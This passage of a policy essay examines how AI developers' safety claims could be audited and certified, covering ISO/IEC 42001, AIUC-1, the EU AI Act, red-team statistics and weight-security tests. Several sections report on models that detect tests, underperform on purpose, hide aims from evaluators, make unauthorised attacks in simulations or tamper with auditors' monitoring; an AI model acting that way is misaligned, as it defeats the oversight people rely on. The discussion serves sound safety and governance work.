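The FAA also took back some of Boeing's powers. Each finished plane needs its own certificate before delivery, and the FAA began issuing these itself for the 737 MAX in late 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. But taking back a power doesn't guarantee a better check. In January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because its bolts were missing, even though the FAA had issued that plane's certificate.

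In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some finished 737 MAX and 787 planes, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This works somewhat like Gujarat's re-checks, because the FAA can compare the faults its inspectors find with those Boeing's employees report.

### Choosing, paying, re-checking and reporting

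The table compares these arrangements with those in the AI accord.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | 737 MAX | AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the checker?** | The plant | The researchers, at random | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | The developer |
| **Who pays?** | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate at first | Boeing | The developer |
| **Who re-checks?** | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The FAA, with too few specialists | Nobody specified |
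| **Who sees the findings?** | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Boeing, and the FAA if somebody tells it | A committee of the developer's board |

Random assignment would be harder for AI than for textile factories. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, and replacing the auditor every year would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about a client. For example, a developer could get an auditor for three years and be unable to end the arrangement early. This would work only if there were several competent auditors to draw from, and if they weren't hoping to sell the developer other services.

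The developers could still pay for the audits. The problem in Gujarat was that a plant could stop hiring an auditor who reported the truth. If the six signatories paid a fixed levy into a common fund, and someone else used it to hire the auditors, an auditor would not lose work by writing an unwelcome report.

A second team could re-check the auditor's work by repeating a sample of its tests. The developer would have to keep the exact model version the auditor examined, because a different version might give different results. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. Two laboratories that measure dust in the same chimney should nearly agree, but two competent experts can honestly disagree about whether a developer's security is adequate. Paying them to agree might encourage both to give the conventional answer.

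The findings matter most in the Boeing case, because people inside the company had seen the danger and the FAA hadn't. Illinois has put rules for auditors into its AI law, and some proposals would have governments certify AI much as the FAA certifies aircraft. Any such scheme could require auditors to send their test results and unresolved objections to the government at the same time as to the developer. Keeping these reports confidential would largely address developers' fair objection that publishing some findings would help thieves or rivals. The regulator would also need enough specialists to understand the reports, and the FAA didn't have enough for the 737 MAX.

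## Certificates for AI management systems and the European Union's standards

AI companies can already pay an outside body to certify their AI management systems. Anda Bologa reports in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the White House accord. Bologa doesn't mention certificates at the other three signatories, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but the list may not be complete.

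ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as the origin of training data, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

### How the audit runs

ISO doesn't inspect anyone. Private certification bodies do the audits, in much the same order as for ISO 9001:

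1. The organisation chooses the scope, which may be a single product or department. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for only parts of their AI operations.
2. In the first stage, auditors read the organisation's policies and risk assessments and decide whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the policies.
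4. The organisation corrects any serious failures. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year and repeat the full audit before renewing it.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on general rules that forbid certifiers from advising clients on systems they will later audit, and adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they need for an audit. It came out in 2025, more than a year after ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2026, the British accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

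The client still chooses and pays the certifier, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers more closely than Gujarat's pollution board supervised its auditors, but they mostly check how certifiers work and don't usually repeat the audits.

### A certified firm with a failing model

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods to use and when to do so, and to keep evidence of the results. The clause doesn't specify what the results must be, so a certificate doesn't show that the organisation achieved any particular result.

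Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot refuses to help people make nerve gas. In this hypothetical case, the target is 99 refusals in 100 requests, and the chatbot refuses 70. Staff record the result, report it to managers and start work on a fix. An auditor who asks for the method, the result and the plan will find all three, so the developer can keep its certificate while its chatbot helps with 30 of every 100 requests. A second developer with an identical chatbot and a target of 60 would meet its target and have no failure to record.

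The auditor could object if the first developer had skipped the test or hidden the result. That check is useful because a company that keeps honest records of its failures is more likely to fix them. But the customer can't learn from the certificate which of the two developers set the higher target, or that both chatbots failed 30 times.

### Guidance without a certificate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers similar topics to ISO/IEC 42001, but no certificate exists for it, so a company can announce that it follows the framework without holding a certificate that a certifier could suspend or withdraw.

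NIST can write requirements that an assessor can mark as met or unmet, as it did with the 110 in SP 800-171 for defence contractors. Its AI framework instead describes good results for an organisation to aim at and lets the organisation choose which matter most and how to reach them. This makes the framework easy to use and adapt, but an auditor would have to turn it into a list of requirements before assessing an organisation against it.

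### Certificates that include tests

Some private schemes test the AI system as well as the organisation. The best known is AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, which can take actions such as sending e-mails or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

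In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its own AI products. The product went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for made-up answers and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The number of tests doesn't show how difficult they were.

The table compares AIUC-1 with the alternatives. SOC 2, in the third column, is an accountant's examination of how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data.

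| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes it?** | ISO and IEC committees | NIST | The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | AIUC, with a consortium of companies |
| **What do outsiders examine?** | The management system | Nothing | The company's controls | An agent and the controls around it |
| **Who does the work?** | A certification body | Nobody | An accounting firm | An audit firm, with AIUC running the tests |
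| **Who oversees the checkers?** | Accreditation bodies | Nobody | The accounting profession and state licensing boards | AIUC |
| **What does the company get?** | A certificate | Nothing | A report | A certificate |

Large companies that buy AI agents are the main audience for AIUC-1, and some help write it. The consortium's members include JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. Several members also sell AI products, so they may want a standard their own agents can pass.

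In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser finds AIUC-1 useful but identifies several weaknesses. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and which of its tools to include. The seller also picks the auditor. Documents alone can be enough to meet some controls on safety and effects on society.

The most serious weakness is that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zeltser compares this to credit rating, in which companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused damage.

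This reply is stronger than it may seem, since UL also began with insurers. But the incentive depends on how much AIUC would have to pay out relative to what it earns from certificates and premiums. It also applies only to insured losses, so AIUC has little financial reason to test for a catastrophe that the policies exclude.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, agreed with AIUC to combine SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. The two organisations describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). They are still piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027, the Journal of Accountancy reports. The review is mainly for companies deciding whether to rely on a supplier.

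Accountants have long worked under independence rules, but SOC 2 has its own quality problems. Many companies want a report only because a contract requires one, and some firms promise to produce it quickly and easily. The Journal of Accountancy has described how templates can lead to boilerplate reports. One accountant told the journal that if a customer rejects such a report, "it's not worth the paper it's on". Customers can therefore help enforce quality if they read the reports.

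Avani Desai runs Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomes the pairing but says that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack independence or expertise. Desai wants the AI accord's signatories to set minimum qualifications for auditors and make them disclose conflicts of interest. The accord doesn't stop a firm from taking payment to assess controls that it helped a developer design. Stricter rules would probably benefit Schellman, but they would also address the problem that ruined Gujarat's audits.

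### How a European standard gets legal force

In all these private schemes, the pressure to get a certificate comes from customers. The European Union has tied standards to a law, the AI Act, which places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for these systems. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. This is as hard to test as "adequately" in Reese's Law on batteries, and the EU's solution is similar. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a detailed standard. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't take part in the drafting. According to the Commission, they then check the finished text against the Act. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal,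 which makes it a harmonised standard.

A harmonised standard gives a "presumption of conformity". If a company's system meets the standard, authorities must assume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove by some other means that its system is accurate enough. Most companies will probably find it safer to follow the standard.

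This gives private committees a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure the organisations writing the AI standards are more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

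### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act does not require an outside check of every high-risk system:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| **AI in products that other EU safety laws cover**, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law names, often an outside body |
| **Biometric systems**, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise an outside body |
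| **Other uses on the Act's list**, such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and border control | The maker |

The EU therefore relies on self-declaration for most of the uses on its list. Authorities can fine makers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The UK's law on connected devices is similar, but outsiders can easily check most of its requirements. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the software was biased, and the employer may not know either. The chance of detection will depend mainly on how often authorities ask for evidence and whether they have staff who can understand it.

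Finishing the standards for biometric systems can reduce outside checks, because a maker that follows them no longer needs an outside body to assess its system. This makes sense if the standards are specific enough to leave little room for judgment. If they mostly concern process, the maker will judge its own system against targets it chose.

The EU calls its approved outside assessors "notified bodies". National governments have to appoint authorities to approve them, and many were slow to set up the system. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives delays in national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason complying was harder than expected.

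### Why the standards ran late

Late standards were the other main reason. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August, but the committees missed that date too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

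That explanation is believable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group had warned in 2024 that too few people understood both AI and certification, and that those who did would have too much work. The EU had also written "appropriate" into its law and left the hardest part to the committees, who had to settle questions that have no agreed technical answer, such as how much bias is acceptable in hiring software.

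The EU responded by postponing the duties. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The delay shows a risk of tying a law to standards that don't exist yet. Companies that dislike the law's duties have no reason to hurry the standards committees, and they employ many of the experts the committees need. The shortage of experts is enough to explain the delay, even if no company stalled on purpose. If the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce vague requirements without them or postpone the duties a second time.

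### The first harmonised standard

By October 2026 the committees had finished one standard for the Act, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft, prEN 18286, for comment in October 2025 and adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to recognise it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules. That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

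EN 18286 is for companies that provide high-risk systems and follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires these companies to have a quality-management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute. In a webinar, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with the existing standards and found that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires a strategy for complying with the Act. BSI sells certification, so it benefits when companies need more than one certificate, but Bologa also concludes that the standards overlap without being interchangeable. Large companies can afford to follow both EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, but small ones may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

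The first standard to emerge, EN 18286, was therefore another one about how a company is organised. It probably came first because a committee can borrow much of a quality-management standard from older ones. A company that follows EN 18286 will have procedures for testing its hiring software, but the standard gives no presumption that the software meets Article 15's accuracy requirement. The committees are still working on standards for accuracy and the Act's other technical requirements.

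### The code of practice

None of these standards is for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The AI Act covers those models in a separate chapter, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on these duties. It instead points developers to a code of practice published in July 2025.

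The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

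Signing the code has three main benefits for a developer. The developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, the Commission focuses on whether the developer is following the code instead of investigating each duty from scratch, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide, so a signatory that follows the code fully could still have to defend itself.

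Some of the code's wording would be hard for an outsider to check. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign four responsibilities for managing severe risks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. Developers must describe these roles in their safety frameworks, so an outsider with the framework can check this. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company's culture is healthy.

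The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, tries to make this commitment more specific. It analyses the wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities. The checklist is a good example of how to turn a promise into something an auditor can use, though it isn't law.

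The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. On 17 September the European AI Board, which brings together national governments, discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, Brinsa (2026) wrote that the agenda looked like that of a regulator already working on cases. An agenda is weak evidence of enforcement, though, and four months is too short to judge whether the threat of fines has changed what developers do.

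### Is it too early to certify AI?

Critics of early certification argue that it will lock in immature methods. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and some models can detect when they are being tested. If a standard requires today's methods, companies will train staff and build systems around those methods, auditors will learn to check them, and both groups will resist paying to change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry that companies may do no more than meet the minimum requirements. The car makers' braking pledge kept its test at 25 mph for years, although many cars could do better.

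Defenders reply that standards can be revised. The publisher of UL 4200A strengthened its battery standard within months after the regulator found it too weak. The AICPA proposed new criteria for SOC 2 in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Waiting also has a drawback, since auditors learn by auditing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group knew that AI standards had serious gaps but thought the first certification schemes could be highly effective if they built on existing work on governance and risk.

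Standards can be revised, as the defenders say, but revision may be too slow. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. The Commission requested its AI standards in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and the first harmonised standard arrived 41 months later. A test of dangerous capabilities that took as long to revise would be useless for most of its life. UL 4200A changed quickly because a regulator was about to impose its own rule and methods for testing battery compartments were already well known.

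The objection is therefore much stronger for some requirements than others. Rules about keeping test records, limiting who can copy a model's weights or giving outsiders access before release are unlikely to be out of date in two years, and certifiers could start checking them now. Specific tests and pass marks will go out of date quickly. A standard could leave these to a separate list that a small expert body updates every few months, with an expiry date for each test.

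AIUC-1's quarterly retests come closest to this today. If the tests change often, certificates issued in March and September may not mean the same thing, so each would have to state which version of the tests the system passed. Whoever controls the list of tests would also have great power over which companies pass. AIUC-1's list is controlled by a company that sells insurance to those companies.

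## What an outsider can verify about a frontier AI model

It is much easier for an outsider to confirm that a developer tested a model before release than to confirm that the model is safe. Developers' safety claims fall into roughly four types, which need different evidence and access:

| Claim | Example | Evidence | Access an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone followed a procedure** | An outside team tested the model for four weeks before release | Contracts, access logs, dated reports, interviews | Documents and staff |
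| **A control is in place** | Nobody can open the weights without a second person's approval | Settings, access lists, an attempt to get round the control | Internal systems, and sometimes buildings |
| **The model behaves a certain way in tests** | The chatbot refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with nerve gas | Results that the outsider can reproduce | The exact version that customers will use |
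| **Something dangerous is absent** | The model can't help design a weapon, or has no hidden aim | Determined attempts to bring it out, and study of the model's internal workings | A version without safeguards, the weights and the training records |

Auditors can check an AI company's procedures and controls much as they would at any other company, although records can be false. A laboratory can repeat tests of a model's behaviour.

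It is much harder to establish that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. If a tester gets a model to design a working weapon, that proves the model can do it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester lacked the skill, the time or the right prompt. Unfortunately, the promises that matter most for catastrophic risks tend to be that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Rewriting "we will protect model weights"

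A promise to protect model weights is a good candidate for rewriting as a certifiable requirement because it concerns controls. The White House signatories scored lower on this promise than on any other. It doesn't specify which attackers the controls must stop, even though stopping an intelligence agency takes stronger controls than stopping an amateur.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND (2024), fills this gap with five security levels, each with its own list of controls. Level 1 stops only trivial attacks. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND thought nobody could achieve it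 yet.

Suppose a developer chooses level 3. The table turns some of RAND's controls into requirements, with illustrative numbers:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is on a listed server, and none is on a laptop | The list, and a scan of the company's network for other copies |
| At most 40 named people may work with the weights, and each session needs a second person's approval | The access list and a random sample of 50 sessions |
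| Staff reach the weights only through software that prevents copying | The software's code and settings, and an attempt to copy a file |
| The system logs every session, and security staff investigate alerts within 24 hours | The logs, and the response to an alert that the assessor sets off |
| The developer meets all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, the defence contractors' standard | An outside assessment with a score of 110 |

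Controls that look sound one by one can still fail together, so RAND also calls for attacks by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The test could run like this:

1. The developer puts a decoy file, as large as the real weights, behind the same protections.
2. The attackers get eight weeks, the design documents, and an ordinary employee's laptop and password.
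3. The developer passes if it meets every requirement in the table and the attackers get less than 1% of the decoy out.
4. The assessor checks the access list every month, and repeats the attack every year and after any move to a new data centre.

An outsider with this evidence can decide whether the developer has kept its promise. The public would need only the result and its date, so details that could help thieves can stay confidential.

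The rewritten promise still depends on judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts to draw up its levels. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about some details of level 3 and more deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A committee that settled on 40 would be compromising between them. A pass also shows only that one team failed in eight weeks, and a foreign government could keep trying for years.

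RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the research ideas that make models better. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give them away in a short conversation, and a decoy file could not test for that kind of leak. RAND also notes that the measures at the lower levels closely match practices that most frontier developers might already follow. If so, certifying those levels would mostly require developers to prove what they already do.

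### Where "unacceptable risk" resists rewriting

"We will not release a model that poses unacceptable risk" is much harder to convert into a certifiable requirement. Some words need only a definition. "Release" could mean sale to the public, early access for a few partners or use inside the company. Internal use matters because a model can do damage without going on sale, as OpenAI recognised when a research model got onto the internet in September 2026. "A model" could mean the model alone or the model with the tools, memory and filters that customers get.

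"Risk" is harder, because it depends on how likely a disaster is, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to base an estimate on. "Unacceptable" is a judgment about how much danger other people should bear. The developer has a commercial interest in the answer, and an auditor may be an expert in testing but has no authority to decide for the public.

A developer could still write a substitute that outsiders can check, as in this example, where the numbers are again made up. Before anyone outside the research team uses a model, an outside group would give it 100 tasks that biologists consider steps towards a weapon. If the model completed more than five, the developer would not release it until added safeguards brought the number down to zero in a repeat test. The test records and the release date would show whether the developer had complied.

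But this is a different promise, because a developer could keep it and still release a model that is dangerous in ways the 100 tasks don't cover. The original promise covered every danger, but nobody could prove that a developer had broken it. Somebody also has to decide whether the limit should be five, two or twenty, and that decision is political as well as technical. A certifier can check a limit once it exists, but it would be better for a government to set it than for the developer to do so.

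### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* requests and it handles every one safely. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three", which drug-safety specialists use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time. If people use the model ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure.

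A test that finds no failures gives less assurance when the failure in question is rarer and more harmful. Ten thousand useful answers a day about making a virus more contagious could be a catastrophe, while the same number of rude replies would be a nuisance.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how low a failure rate eight public test sets can establish. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, can at best show that a model fails less than once in 174 requests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. The largest set has 2,100 prompts and can at best show a failure rate below one in 701.

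Kaur's point is that such tests are good for some purposes. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes only 299 clean trials, and seven of the eight sets are large enough for that. Kaur also shows how a regulator could turn a judgment about costs into a number of tests. Suppose it thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that before testing it considers the model equally likely to be either. It should then approve the model only if clean tests have reduced the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 in 100. If an unsafe model fails at rate *p* and a safe one half as often, then:

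odds after testing = odds before × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

The regulator needs 915 clean trials for *p* = 1% and about 92,000 for *p* = 0.01%. It still has to judge what is "unacceptable", but this method requires it to put that judgment in writing.

The choice of statistical formula affects which models pass. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI with Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious formula. With it, 3,000 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.2%. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough, and that some chance of error always remains, which regulators have to accept. At 95% confidence, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass one time in 20.

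Developers seldom publish even the figures these calculations need. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. In an early report, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A standard could require developers to publish these numbers, which would take almost no extra work because they already have them.

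### How real use differs from a test

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often break the first assumption by writing many versions of one request. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The prompts then count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.19%.

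Deliberate attacks undermine the calculation more, because attackers search for failures instead of meeting them by chance. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker who tries 3,000 independent variations has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse it or post it online, which makes the average failure rate a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

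People also find uses that the testers never thought of. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests. The comparison covers ordinary use, so it doesn't show how closely the test sets match real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

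The calculation also applies only to the version tested. An updated model has its own failure rate, so 3,000 failure-free trials of the old version put no firm limit on the new version's rate. A certifier could retest every version, or accept earlier results when the developer can show that a change was minor, but the second option would require a definition of "minor".

The best answer to deliberate attack is to hire attackers. Kaur warns that an expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each attempt builds on the last. One trial can still be worth a lot if the expert is good at telling dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a team finds a serious failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were:

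(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team also finds failures in 85% of safe models, finding nothing lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. So a team's success rate is a poor guide to its value unless we also know how often it raises false alarms.

A developer can measure the 90% by having the team test a model that the developer knows is dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them. The attackers in the weight-protection test could show their skill in the same way, by first breaking into a deliberately weakened system.

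### Auditing the whole company

Even a perfect test of one model could give the wrong impression of its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the whole company instead. Auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as chatbot addiction.

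An auditor who examines only a developer's main product can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. The developer may also have research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions, any of which could be more dangerous. The same weights can become riskier when the developer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. A company may also secure its public product well but leave its training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for these mistakes, in which an auditor takes a part for the whole.

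The paper defines four assurance levels, which state how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs and dates are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and it describes the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the audit could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with the option of turning safety filters off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already, with early pilots done |
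| **2. Moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| **3. High** | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety communications | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
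| **4. Very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks of hardware, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed large investments soon after January. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

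At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the audited model is the one customers get. Level 3 also requires that somebody other than the developer pay the auditors, which would remove the financial dependence that undermined Gujarat's pollution audits.

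If the White House accord required auditors to publish their level of assurance, readers could tell a three-week audit from one that took a year. Companies that spend billions on computing can probably afford a deeper audit, so the main obstacles are access and expertise.

Developers reasonably object to deep access because every auditor who can see the weights or training methods could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, with legal penalties for leaks. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors sometimes do. Without this rule, a developer could improve its report by withholding evidence.

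Audit conclusions would also expire. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as who has the power to stop a release, once or twice a year, and new releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated monitoring would cover things that change daily. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, so critics may suspect them of trying to create business for their employers, but the proposal is unusually frank about what each level of audit can't detect.

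### Can tests rule out a hidden aim?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that tests can't provide. Many of the 21 laws, frameworks and other governance documents they reviewed treat risk assessments, test results and incident reports as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape its developer's control. They accept that tests can be enough to measure bias, or to show that a dangerous ability is present. But a model that hides an aim whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model without that aim, so more tests of the same sort don't help.

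*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an October report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's newer models made fewer unauthorised attacks in simulations. But the newer models also remarked more often that they might be in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

Seth and Sankarapu want the law to limit how much weight regulators give to behavioural tests and to have outside examiners also study models' internal activity. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool trained to recognise a pattern in that activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

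That result is impressive, but the probe would be less useful if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 99 in 100 flags would be false alarms. A probe also needs examples to learn from, and there are none for an aim that nobody has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods of this kind aren't mature enough to close the gap, and outside examiners rarely get the access they need to use them.

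The argument is logically correct, and it is strongest for hidden aims. Abilities are harder to hide because testers can remove a model's safeguards or train it further on the task, and an ability that still doesn't appear is probably weak or missing. No such method works reliably for aims, so no one can currently know enough to certify that a model has no hidden ones. A certifier could honestly state that named examiners looked for hidden aims, with stated access and methods, and found none.

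### Hardware that records the test

Secure hardware can help with the simpler problem of verifying which test ran on which model. Many modern processors can create a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. Through a procedure called remote attestation, the processor can also sign a statement of exactly what software is running inside, and anyone can check the signature from a distance.

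Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use this for AI:

1. The sealed area starts up, and the processor signs proof that it is running the agreed software.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests.
3. The tests run. The processor signs a record that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the tests, and the record goes into a public log.
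4. When a customer later uses the model in similar hardware, the hardware compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and refuses to run a different model.

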